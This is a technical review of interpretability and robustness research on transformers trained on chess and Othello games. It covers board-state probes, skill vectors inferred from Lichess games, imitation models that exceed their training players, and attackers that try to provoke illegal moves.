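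| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random-game Othello model scored higher on every measure, but this does not show that random games produce a clearer world model. Chess has 768 combinations of piece and square to detect, while Othello has 128, and many chess pieces are rare on any given square. Even the untrained Othello network scored higher than the untrained chess network. Isolating the effect of the data would require comparing two chess models, one trained on human games and one on random games.

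Reconstruction was much better than coverage in both games because many features respond to combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a feature reliably indicates both pieces when active but misses most other boards that contain one of them. This is another possible explanation for the blurred pawns in Karvonen's intervention. If the model encodes common groups of pieces together, removing one piece may weaken the signal for the rest of the group.

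Davis and colleagues found sparse autoencoders much less useful for changing the model's board state. Edits based on them left about 41% of the probability on legal tokens, almost the same as with no edit. Their autoencoders also recovered the board less accurately than linear probes did, so the failure is stronger evidence of a limit in this method than of one in the chess model.

Karvonen and colleagues also used linear probes to test for features of the position other than piece locations. The F1 score was 1.00 both for whether the player to move is in check and for castling rights, but only 0.67 for whether a piece is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose its own king. Pins affect which moves are legal, so the model must handle them somehow to reach a legal-move rate of 99.6%, perhaps with a nonlinear code or by relying on moves that are usually safe. The score was 0.68 for forks,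 in which one piece attacks several valuable pieces. Forks matter for strategy but not for legality, so training on random games should do little to make a chess model represent them.

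## What models trained on Lichess games encode about player skill

The moves in a Lichess game carry information about the players as well as the board. A player who leaves a queen undefended on move 8 is more likely than most to blunder again by move 20. A model can therefore lower its loss by estimating how strong the players are, and there is good evidence that chess models do this.

### What the player's level is worth

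Take one position, and let M be the next move and K the level of the player who makes it. For a model that ignores K, the lowest possible average loss is the entropy H(M). For a model that knows K, it is the average entropy within each level, H(M | K). The saving is the mutual information between move and level:

I(M; K) = H(M) − H(M | K) = Σₖ P(k) KL(P(m | k) ‖ P(m)).

It is zero only if players of every level choose their moves with the same probabilities.

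Suppose that half of the players are strong and half are weak. Strong players choose move A with probability 0.8 and weak players with probability 0.4, and all other moves count as a single alternative. The overall probability of A is then 0.6, and the entropy is 0.673 nats. The entropy is 0.500 nats among strong players and 0.673 among weak ones, or 0.587 on average, so knowing a player's level reduces the entropy by about 0.09 nats.

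The model has to infer the player's level from earlier moves. By Bayes' rule, after a player chooses A, the probability that the player is strong rises from 0.50 to (0.5 × 0.8)/0.6, or 0.67. Each further A in a position of this kind doubles the odds that the player is strong, and any other choice divides them by three. One observed move lowers the expected loss in the next such position by only 0.014 nats, about a sixth of the reduction from knowing the player's level, but the estimate improves as the game goes on.

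Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue more generally that models trained to predict sequences from several sources must learn to adapt to context. A collection of human games fits this description because players differ in level, and a player's level hardly changes within a game. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) gives a reason for a model to track the level even when it does not affect the next move. To minimise its loss, the model must also retain whatever helps it predict much later tokens. For example, nearly everyone recaptures a queen, whatever their level, but the players' level will help predict their moves again a few moves later.

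Player skill does not vary in random legal games because the same program makes every move. The mutual information between moves and skill, I(M; K), is therefore zero, and estimating skill does not help a model predict moves. In Karvonen's Stockfish games, only Black's strength varied, so only an estimate of Black's skill could help.

### Reading ratings from activations

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from the Lichess models' activations between turns 25 and 35, since earlier moves reveal less about skill. Its average error was 150 rating points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network.

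The narrow range of ratings makes these figures hard to interpret. In most of the games, the ratings were between 1,550 and 1,900, so even a poor probe can keep its error fairly low by guessing a rating near the middle. Probes also have little to detect, because players rated 1,700 and 1,900 make many of the same moves.

Karvonen therefore trained probes to classify players as rated either below 1,550 or above 2,050. The best probe on the 16-layer model classified 90.5% of players correctly, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. For the 8-layer model, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%.

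Leaving out the middle of the rating range makes the task much easier. Any two players from different groups are at least 500 rating points apart, a gap that gives the stronger player an expected score of about 95% under the Elo formula. The average rating in the training data, 1,690, falls in the range Karvonen left out. The result shows that the activations distinguish clearly weak players from clearly strong ones, but it doesn't show how well they distinguish two typical Lichess players.

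On Garg's scale, with the untrained network's accuracy as the baseline, the 16-layer model's probe closes 69% of the gap to perfect accuracy. This probably understates what the model has learned, because even the best possible probe would score below 100%. A game's moves determine the board exactly but not a player's rating, since a strong player can have a bad game and ratings are imperfect measures of skill.

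Skill probes were most accurate at the final layer, whereas board probes peaked three quarters of the way through both networks. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board state and a range of plausible moves while separately estimating skill, and that the skill estimate influences the choice of move only near the end of the network. But skill probes on the untrained networks also became more accurate with depth, which Karvonen could not explain, so training may not account for all of the rise towards the final layer.

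A probe of this kind might also detect skill indirectly. By turn 25, a game between weak players often looks different from one between strong players, for instance because someone has lost a piece for nothing. A model that tracked only the board would therefore give the probe some information about ratings. Interventions can test whether the direction the probe finds affects how the model plays.

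### The skill vector

Karvonen built a skill vector by averaging the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding this vector at several layers should make the model predict the moves of stronger players, and subtracting it should make the model predict those of weaker players. Subtracting the probe's "low skill" direction from its "high skill" direction gave a second version of the vector, which also worked, but slightly less well.

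The models then played 5,000 games per setting against Stockfish at its lowest level, which Karvonen estimates at about 1,300 Elo. The table gives their scores, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Model and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
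| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector helps only a little when games begin from the normal starting position. The larger model gains 2.7 percentage points, about three times the standard error, but Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which tends to inflate small gains. Karvonen's explanation is that the players in the training data were on average stronger than the model, so the model already plays about as well as it can when it imitates them.

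Subtracting the vector has a much larger effect, but this is weaker evidence that the vector represents skill, because almost any disturbance can make a model play worse. Karvonen accepted only settings in which more than 98% of moves remained legal, which rules out a complete breakdown. That limit is still loose, because at exactly 98%, more than half of games with 40 moves by the model would include at least one illegal attempt. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control, like the one Davis and colleagues used for board edits.

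The gains after random openings are harder to explain as a side effect, because a disturbance unrelated to skill would be very unlikely to raise the score from 16.7% to 43.2%.

### Games that begin with random moves

The random starts were originally a test of how well the models handle unfamiliar games, and the 16-layer model's score fell from about 70% to 17%. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* proposes that the model played badly because it was trained to predict moves, and players who open with 20 random moves are probably weak. If so, the drop does not show that the model had learned only the surface patterns of ordinary games.

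Such evidence accumulates quickly. In the earlier example, if a weak player and a strong one were equally likely at first, five choices in a row other than A make the weak player 243 times as likely as the strong one. The training games contain few if any players who move at random for a while and then play well, so training gives the model no reason to predict strong play after a run of random moves.

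Karvonen tested this idea by applying the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. However, the probe had only two classes and no option for games that resembled neither group, so it may classify a very unusual position as low-skill for reasons unrelated to skill.

The skill vector is better evidence, since adding it restored about half of the lost score in both models. The difference between the two models also supports Karvonen's explanation. The 16-layer model scores 20 points more than the 8-layer model from the normal start, but only one point more after random moves. If both were imitating the same weak players, the larger model's extra ability would not show. Adding the skill vector widens the gap to 12 points.

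A reader of Karvonen's work raised another possibility, that random openings might pull any match towards an even score. Posting on LessWrong as karvonenadam, Karvonen checked this by having different levels of Stockfish play each other, with 5,000 games per setting:

| Stockfish levels | No random moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
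| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5% | 72.8% | 67.5% |

Twenty random opening moves did not reduce the stronger side's score in either match. The stronger side always had White, which Karvonen notes may have helped it after a random opening. Even if random openings pulled scores towards 50%, that could not explain why the chess model's score fell to 17%.

These matches do not test whether unfamiliar positions are a problem for the model, because Stockfish calculates its moves by searching ahead and doesn't depend on training on similar positions. The transformer in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* is a closer comparison. It takes only the current board as input and learned from Stockfish's preferred moves, so it has no move history from which to infer skill and no weak players to imitate. If it plays worse on strange boards, unfamiliarity is the likely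 cause.

How much worse the model played depended on the kind of board. It chose Stockfish's top move 56% of the time on ordinary test positions, 30% on boards with extra pieces from pawn promotions, a kind of board removed from its training data, and only 2% on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. On puzzles with a single good move, however, accuracy fell only from 70.5% on familiar kinds of board to 67.7% on unfamiliar ones. The other sets also differ in how many good moves a position offers, which affects how often any player matches Stockfish's top move.

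Unfamiliarity can therefore lower the quality of a model's moves without any inference about skill, and it may account for some of the half of the lost score that the skill vector did not restore. Karvonen acknowledges this but notes that a more precise intervention might also have restored more. Starting games from balanced positions that weak human players had reached could separate the effects of unfamiliarity and skill inference, because such positions are familiar to a Lichess model but still indicate low skill. If the model's score fell as far as it does after random moves, skill inference would be enough to explain the result.

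### Models that receive the rating as an input

When a model imitates a weak player, it might stop analyzing parts of the position, or it might analyze them but not use the results to choose its move. Karvonen's experiments do not show which happens, but two studies from 2026 examine the question in models that predict human moves from the board and a stated rating. With these models, researchers can change the rating while keeping the position and the model's weights fixed.

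In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a model with 11 rating settings from below 1,100 to at least 2,000. They collected more than a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They used linear probes to test its activations for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes' average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept the standard deviation across the settings was only 0.57 percentage points.

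If some of the concepts are rare, a probe can score well on them by always predicting "absent", so the 96% may overstate how well the model encodes them. The lack of change between rating settings is more informative, because it shows that the model at low ratings still encodes a threat even when its next move does not address it.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, separately for each concept. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest setting and applied it unchanged to the lower ones. Activations at low settings therefore contain most of what the model needs to find these moves. From the second-lowest band upwards, a layer trained for one concept did worse than the original on positions chosen for other concepts,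 so the retraining did not make the model stronger in general. Some of the improvement may come from each layer learning that the best move in the positions chosen for its concept usually deals with one particular threat.

Maia-2 receives the board as input, so its results do not show whether a model that must reconstruct the board from moves would track it equally well while imitating weak players. Karvonen's requirement of more than 98% legal moves suggests that such a model largely would.

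The newer Maia-3 represents a rating k as a point on a straight line between two learned vectors:

eₖ = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

Changing Maia-3's rating input is therefore much like adding a multiple of Karvonen's skill vector. Maia-3's designers built this line into the network, but Karvonen's models learned a usable skill direction without any rating in their input.

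Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each of the 128 attention heads in Maia-3, an eight-layer network, and measured how much the score of a given move changed at ratings from 700 to 2,500. For moves that forked the king and queen, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers as the rating rose, with the largest shift when a knight made the fork. Blunders showed a smaller shift in the same direction, even though the model gave them lower probabilities at higher ratings, so growing confidence in a move can't explain the pattern. Like the results from Karvonen's probes, these findings place much of the skill-related computation in later layers.

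### Models that outplay the players they learned from

A model trained to imitate human players can play better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500, but the model with a cap of 1,500 did not exceed its cap.

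The improvement depends on how a program picks moves from the model's probabilities. At temperature τ, the program picks each move with probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the model's probability for that move. At τ = 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and as τ approaches zero it nearly always picks the most probable move. The two successful models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures.

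Zhang and colleagues prove that exact imitation cannot be enough under simple assumptions. If n players are equally likely to have made the move in every position, the best predictor f̄ is the average of their move probabilities. Its expected reward R is then the average of theirs:

R(f̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

An average cannot exceed the best player's result. The proof does not cover cases where some players are more likely than others to have reached a position. Zhang and colleagues note that weighting players by this likelihood might allow a model to do better even at τ = 1.

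Sampling at a low temperature works like a vote, because it favors the move that players choose most often. Suppose that A is the best move in the earlier example. The strong players choose it 80% of the time, and a model that samples from the average plays it 60% of the time. A model that always picks the most probable move plays it every time. It would do so even if it were trained only on games by the weak players, who choose A 40% of the time, as long as no single mistake is more common than A.

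For the model with a cap of 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a vote mainly removes occasional large blunders.

A majority vote cannot remove mistakes that most players share. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on statements by simulated experts about a fictional world. When each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. If the experts share misconceptions, they have to write more often about what they know well for correct statements to outnumber the misconceptions.

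Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the model capped at 1,500 to less diverse training data. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, mostly openings and endgames, and found less variety in the data with higher caps. In their account, a player rated 1,000 plays like a player rated 1,500 who makes extra random errors, but a player rated 1,500 does not play like a player rated 2,000 who makes such errors.

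Three models are too few to establish this, since raising the cap changes both the players' strength and the diversity of their moves. The results also fit the simpler explanation that the models' size or training length limited all three to about 1,500 whatever the cap, since none clearly exceeded that level.

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) further trained Zhang and colleagues' three models and Karvonen's 16-layer model to imitate grandmasters. Among the versions based on Zhang and colleagues' models, those whose original training games had a higher rating cap played somewhat better. The versions based on Karvonen's model played much better still, which Frisoni and colleagues attribute to the more varied games in its original training data, which had no rating cap. But Karvonen's model also processed about 60 billion characters in its original training,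 compared with roughly 12.5 billion for each of the others, so the comparison does not separate the effect of diverse players from that of longer training.

It is also unclear how much the capped models encode about individual players. Zhang and colleagues plotted the models' final-layer activations in two dimensions and interpreted the clusters as reflecting both the game state and the players' identities. They coloured each game by White's chance of winning or by its length, so the evidence for player identity is indirect. Applying Karvonen's skill probe to these models would be a more direct test.

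### From skill to individual style

Players of equal strength also differ in the openings and kinds of position they prefer. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) trained a chess model on 244 million fast games by 47,864 Lichess players, learning a vector of 256 numbers to represent each player's style. Given 100 games by one of these players, the method identified the right person 94.4% of the time.

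Human moves contain far more information about the player than a rating does. A model like Karvonen's can use only a little of it because it sees one game at a time. Omi and colleagues can blend vectors that represent players' styles, for example to move gradually from a weaker player's style to a stronger one's.

Frisoni and colleagues looked for individual style in models trained only on move records. They fine-tuned ten copies of Karvonen's 16-layer model, each on about 1,200 to 11,000 games by a different grandmaster, counting only that player's moves in the loss. Before fine-tuning, the model predicted 46.3% of the grandmasters' moves in new games, averaged over the ten players. Afterwards, the model fine-tuned on a player's games predicted 48.3% of that player's moves on average, and the other nine models predicted 46.6%.

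The difference is small but fairly consistent. For nine of the ten players, the player's own model did better than the average of the other models. Each model also gave its own player's moves a higher probability in the middlegame and endgame, so memorised openings do not explain the whole effect. The models' activations on their own players' games were most distinctive in layers 10 to 14, slightly earlier than the final layer, where Karvonen found skill easiest to read.

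A player's apparent personal style may partly reflect when they played. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), which adapts Maia-2 to 16 champions of the twentieth century, cautions that opening theory changed between their eras. The same concern applies to Frisoni and colleagues' games, which date from 1984 to 2025.

Training on grandmasters' games also made the models stronger. Against the lowest level of Stockfish, Karvonen's original model scored 54.1% and the ten copies trained on these games scored between 57.8% and 65.6%. An illegal move lost the game immediately in this test, and the copies completed only about 78% to 87% of their games without one. When a program allowed only legal moves, the average score of the five best copies rose 13 points, from 64.1% to 77.1%, which was more than the 10 points they had gained from training on grandmasters' games.

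## Six chess datasets compared under one design

Balogh and Jelasity trained the same network, with the same settings, on each of six collections of chess games. Their models therefore differ mainly in the games they were trained on, whereas Karvonen's chess models and Li and colleagues' Othello models differ in too many other ways to show what the source of the games contributes. At 500,000 games each, a model trained on random legal games and one trained on strong human games chose legal moves equally often on unseen games of their own kind. With larger collections, an attacker that searches for mistakes succeeded far more often against the model trained on random games than against the one trained on Lichess games, though part of that gap comes from how the test counts failures.

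### Legal moves and readable boards

The network is a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 86 million parameters. Balogh and Jelasity trained each model for three passes through its collection, which contained no game longer than 150 plies. They used four training objectives: next-move prediction, the probability distribution objective described earlier, and each of these combined with a board-state probe trained alongside the model. They trained 24 models, one for each pairing of the six collections with the four objectives, and then repeated all 24 with LLaMA, a newer architecture.

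The table covers the GPT-2 models trained only on next-move prediction.

| Collection | Games | Plies | Legal-move rate | Square accuracy | Piece accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal | 500,000 | 48 million | 96.3% | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| Random legal | 2 million | 194 million | 99.1% | 91.8% | 78.6% |
| Random legal | 10 million | 969 million | 99.86% | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Millionbase | 500,000 | 37 million | 96.4% | 90.1% | 74.7% |
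| Stockfish | 7.9 million | 642 million | 99.77% | 96.4% | 88.6% |
| Lichess | 16.2 million | 1,138 million | 99.85% | 97.0% | 91.8% |

Random games last 97 plies on average, compared with 75 in Millionbase and 70 on Lichess, so counting games understates how much data the random collections hold. The largest random collection has 38% fewer games than the Lichess one but only 15% fewer plies. At 500,000 games each, the random collection has 29% more plies than Millionbase.

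The two models trained on 500,000 games both choose an illegal move about once in 27 positions. The models trained on 10 million random games and on Lichess games do so about once in 700. Random games therefore show no advantage over human games in these results for teaching a model to choose legal moves. However, the legal-move rate measures only the model's top choice, and the argument for random games is mainly about legal moves that people rarely play.

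Balogh and Jelasity also compared the set A of moves to which a model gives at least 1% probability with the set L of legal moves, using

overlap = |A ∩ L| / |A ∪ L|.

The overlap was larger for the models trained on random games. But a model that imitated human players perfectly would also score low, as it would under Vafa and colleagues' cutoff.

Probes recovered the pieces more accurately from the Millionbase model than from the random-game model of the same size, by about 15 percentage points. The difference between the largest random collection and Lichess was about 4 points. Each probe was trained on 50,000 of its model's training games and tested on unseen games, so the positions differed between collections.

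The random positions are probably harder to probe. Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes get worse at locating pieces as a game goes on, and random games last longer. Strong players also put their pieces on a limited number of good squares, which makes guessing easier. An untrained network's scores on each collection would show how much the positions contribute, but the study does not report them. Probing both models on both kinds of game would be an even better test.

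### Attackers that play only legal moves

Nobody can check a model's choice after every legal sequence, but a single illegal choice proves the model unsound. Balogh and Jelasity therefore built attackers that play White against the model and try to make it reply with an illegal move. After a move sequence s, an attacker picks the legal move a that maximizes a function f(s, a), and only f differs between attackers.

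| Attacker | The legal move it picks |
|---|---|
| Illegal Move Oracle | The move after which the model gives the most probability to a single illegal reply |
| Board State Oracle | The move after which a board-state probe makes the largest error |
| Adversarial Detours | The move that the model considers least likely |
| Random mover | Any legal move, at random |
| Model's own move | The legal move that the model considers most likely |

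For the Illegal Move Oracle, the function is

f(s, a) = max M(b | s, a), taken over all illegal replies b,

where M(b | s, a) is the probability that the model gives to b. Adversarial Detours comes from Vafa and colleagues, who used the least likely moves as replacements in their Othello test. The last attacker is close to harmless, because it lets the model play both sides and only corrects White's illegal choices.

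The model always replies with its most probable choice (greedy decoding). Most of these games would otherwise be identical, so each test uses 1,000 different ten-ply openings from the model's own training games. The attack succeeds if the model ever makes an illegal choice, which includes predicting that the game is over when it is not.

Under next-move prediction, the Illegal Move Oracle beat the model trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time and the Lichess model about 39% of the time. The table also includes two harder tests. In one, a variant of the oracle adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the largest. In the other, the original oracle plays against a model that samples each token from its four most probable options.

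| Collection | Random mover | Model's own moves | Oracle, summed probabilities | Oracle, sampled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 95.4% | 41.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Random, 2 million | 85.4% | 40.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Random, 10 million | 67.3% | 17.2% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 82.3% | 51.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 7.9 million | 14.9% | 19.0% | 64.4% | 78.7% |
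| Lichess, 16.2 million | 10.7% | 28.7% | 48.1% | 65.4% |

None of the models is sound. The oracle beats both models trained on 500,000 games almost every time, so it can't show which of the two is more reliable.

The oracle can also succeed in nearly every game against a model that chooses legal moves in almost all positions, because it checks the position after each of its own legal moves and needs only one where the model makes an illegal move. With about 30 legal moves at each turn and 70 turns before ply 150, it can search some 2,100 positions in a game. If the model trained on 10 million random games made illegal choices independently at its ordinary rate of 0.14%, the oracle would find at least one such position in 95% of games, close to the 97% observed. This estimate is rough because real errors cluster.

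The three random collections isolate the effect of size. Going from 500,000 to 10 million games raises piece accuracy from 60% to 88% and lowers the random mover's success from 95% to 67%. The Stockfish model outperforms the largest random-game model even though its collection has a third fewer plies, so size does not explain its advantage.

Replacing GPT-2 with LLaMA did not change the ranking. The oracle's success rates were 98% for 10 million random games, 84% for Stockfish and 66% for Lichess. The study trained one model for each combination of collection, objective and architecture, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

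### Game length, false endings and greedy choices

A model that plays well can avoid errors by ending the game sooner. Against the random mover, the Lichess model's games lasted an average of 50 plies after the opening, though only 11% of them ended in a failure. Most of the others presumably ended when the model checkmated its opponent. A model trained on random games does not tend to play for checkmate, and its games lasted 107 plies, which gave it about twice as many chances to fail.

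Dividing the failures by the model's move count corrects for this. The last two columns below assume that the model made half of the plies after the opening. The final column leaves out false predictions that the game has ended.

| Collection | Games with a failure | Average plies | Failures per 100 model moves | Illegal moves per 100 model moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 95.4% | 79 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
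| Random, 10 million | 67.3% | 107 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 82.3% | 65 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Stockfish, 7.9 million | 14.9% | 52 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lichess, 16.2 million | 10.7% | 50 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At 500,000 games, the difference between 95% and 82% disappears. The two models fail equally often per move, and the Millionbase model makes more illegal moves. The test also differs more from the Millionbase model's training data than from the other model's, because strong players never face an opponent who moves at random.

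Among the models trained on the large collections, the Lichess model fails a sixth as often per game as the model trained on 10 million random games, but a third as often per move. Counting only illegal moves, the two fail about equally often. This last comparison needs care, because illegal moves and false endings together account for only 26 of the 67 percentage points in the random-game model's failure rate, and Balogh and Jelasity do not explain the rest. Many of their models break down suddenly after ply 150, which is beyond the length of any training game, and garbled output then could account for much of the remainder.

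False endings matter even more against the Illegal Move Oracle. They account for 50 percentage points of the random-game model's 97% failure rate, and illegal moves account for 45. The Lichess model's 39% failure rate includes both kinds, so it still does somewhat better than the random-game model on illegal moves alone. A false ending breaks the rules, but it also stops the game. Some of those games might have produced an illegal move later, so 45% is a minimum for how often the oracle could have drawn one.

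Greedy decoding also favours models of human play. Suppose White has not given checkmate, but a model assigns a 15% probability to the end of the game. In a random game with eight movable pieces, the other 85% might be split into about 11% for each piece's starting square, so the model wrongly ends the game. In a human game, one popular reply might have 50%, so the model picks it and makes no error, even though it still assigns 15% to the end of the game. Similarly, a small overestimate can make an illegal move the top choice when the legal moves are equally likely, but rarely when one legal move is a clear favourite.

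The results with sampling support this explanation. When the model samples from its four most probable tokens, the oracle's success rate against the Lichess model rises from about 39% to 65%, while its success rate against the largest random-game model hardly changes. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 59 percentage points to 30. Sampling may also make the Lichess model play worse, which would prolong its games and so contribute to the rise.

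The ranking reversed when Balogh and Jelasity removed the attacker and let each model continue both sides of the game from its opening. The Lichess model failed in 43% of games and the model trained on 10 million random games in 26%. For models trained on 500,000 games, the rates were 76% for Millionbase and 62% for random games. False endings may explain the Lichess model's poor result. In the related test with corrected White moves, it made illegal moves in only 3% of games but falsely ended 21%, and many of the human games it learned from stop before the rules require it.

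### Starting from random openings

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model appeared sound only because its moves led to familiar positions. Human players mostly choose among a few good moves, so a model that imitates them rarely reaches positions unlike those in its training games. To test this, Balogh and Jelasity replaced the ten-ply openings with random legal openings of 20, 40 or 60 plies, none of which appeared in the training set.

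| Model and opening | Illegal Move Oracle | Random mover | Model's own moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, 10 plies from its training games | about 39% | 10.7% | 28.7% |
| Lichess, 20 random plies | 66.7% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Lichess, 40 random plies | 78.5% | 36.0% | 24.4% |
| Lichess, 60 random plies | 86.4% | 49.5% | 35.1% |
| 10 million random games, 10 plies from its training games | 97.2% | 67.3% | 17.2% |

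The oracle's success more than doubles. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the Lichess model has not captured the abstract rules and that large collections of good games can make a model look sound when it is not. The results do show that the model is less reliable in unfamiliar positions, as Vafa and colleagues found for the championship Othello model.

These results don't show that random games would have taught the Lichess model the rules better. Even after 60 random plies, the oracle and the random mover beat the Lichess model less often than they beat the random-game model, although such positions are familiar to the random-game model. The random-game model does better only when White plays the model's own preferred moves. False endings could also change this comparison, since Balogh and Jelasity do not break down the failures after random openings by type. If most of the Lichess model's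 failures were illegal moves, it would make illegal moves in more games than the 45% recorded for the random-game model.

The rise may also have causes other than unfamiliarity. The new openings are longer as well as random, and later positions are harder to track in games from any source. Starting from ply 60 of real Lichess games would separate the effect of length from that of randomness. Random openings may also prolong the rest of the game. They made Karvonen's Lichess models play much worse, and a weaker model takes longer to deliver checkmate, which gives the attacker more turns.

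The study also omits the reverse test, which would start the random-game model from long human openings. Positions from human games are rare in random play, so that model's failure rate might rise there too. If it did, both models would have the same weakness outside their training distribution, and the Lichess result would be little evidence about human games in particular.

### Learning all the legal moves at once

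If human games teach the rules poorly because players avoid most legal moves, then the probability distribution objective, which trains on every legal continuation, should help most with human games. As expected, the share of illegal choices on unseen games fell from 0.15% to 0.02% for Lichess and from 0.23% to 0.09% for Stockfish. It stayed at about 0.15% for the largest random collection, where any legal move could already be selected during play.

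The smaller collections benefited less. The rate of illegal choices fell only from 3.6% to 3.3% with Millionbase and rose from 3.7% to 4.6% with 500,000 random games. Three passes through so few games may not be enough for a model to learn a full list of legal moves, even when a program supplies it.

The tests with attackers seem to contradict the improvement. Against the random mover, models trained with this objective failed in more games, yet most of them survived longer:

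| Collection | Failures, next-move prediction | Failures, all legal moves | Average plies, next-move prediction | Average plies, all legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 95.4% | 97.5% | 79 | 81 |
| Random, 10 million | 67.3% | 87.4% | 107 | 131 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 82.3% | 99.4% | 65 | 49 |
| Stockfish, 7.9 million | 14.9% | 91.3% | 52 | 129 |
| Lichess, 16.2 million | 10.7% | 91.4% | 50 | 132 |

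Balogh and Jelasity emphasise survival and conclude that training a model to treat all legal moves alike teaches it the rules more directly. For the Lichess model, neither survival nor the failure rate supports a firm conclusion. A model trained this way no longer favours winning moves, so its games against the random mover rarely end early in checkmate. They continue to about ply 150, where the model breaks down because none of its training games were longer. The failure rate can therefore rise to 91% even as the average game becomes more than twice as long. Only 17% of the games contain a recorded illegal move or false ending, compared with 7% under next-move prediction, and the model has more than twice as many moves per game in which to make such an error.

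Survival against the Illegal Move Oracle is more informative for models trained on random games, because almost all their games end in a failure under both objectives. Switching objectives raises the average length before failure from 52 to 81 plies with 10 million training games and from 28 to 35 with 2 million, but lowers it from 21 to 19 with 500,000. The switch therefore makes errors harder to provoke if the model has enough data. Stopping all games at ply 150 and reporting errors per move would allow the same comparison for the Lichess and Stockfish models.

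Both measures became worse for Millionbase. Nearly all the failures of the model trained on all legal moves were illegal moves, and they came sooner. Millionbase games contain few positions like those a random opponent creates. The new objective also stops the model from clearly favouring one move, which makes its top choice more likely to be illegal when it is unsure.

The breakdown at ply 150 is evidence that the models were not simply following the rules of chess, which depend on the position and a few facts about the history and are the same at ply 151. The breakdown is also partly technical, because the GPT-2 models learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and places beyond the longest training game are never trained. LLaMA encodes places by their relative distance, and LLaMA models trained on all the legal moves could continue legally past ply 150, though they too became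 less reliable there.

### Kinds of illegal move

A model can make an illegal move because it represents the board incorrectly or because it misapplies the rules. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors into seven kinds. Two of them, moving from an empty square and moving the opponent's piece, clearly point to an incorrect board. The other five are choosing a piece that has no legal move, moving a piece in a direction it can't go, writing something that is not a move, falsely ending the game, and a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and illegal castling. Most of these five could have either cause.

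Across all the models, the most common errors always included moving a piece that had no legal move and errors in the mixed group. A piece may have no legal move because other pieces block it, or because the king is in check and the piece can't help. The Illegal Move Oracle provoked more rule-related errors than the other attackers did. Attackers look for whichever error is easiest to provoke, so these results don't mean that the models rarely lose track of pieces.

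The source of the games affects which pieces a model tends to move illegally. Among the errors that may involve the rules, most were king moves for models trained on random games or on all the legal moves, and pawn moves for models trained on Lichess or Stockfish games with next-move prediction. A king may not move to a square that an enemy piece attacks, so checking a king move can require information from the whole board. Random play also tends to drive kings into the open, where more squares are attacked. Models trained on good play may avoid some of these errors because strong players keep their kings safe, in which case their results would overstate how well they handle checks.

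### Whether the models use the board that probes find

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the boards their probes recover play no causal role in the predictions of most of their models. This seems to conflict with earlier interventions in Othello and chess, in which changing the encoded board changed the predicted moves. The results probably differ because their probes read the last layer, whereas the successful interventions changed the middle layers or many layers at once.

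The study compared two gradients at the last layer, one for the probe's error and one for the error in predicting the next token. Each gradient is the direction in which changing the activations would most increase that error. If the prediction depended on the board encoded in this layer, the two directions should be related. Across 10,000 games per model, their average cosine similarity was at most 0.034, so they were almost perpendicular.

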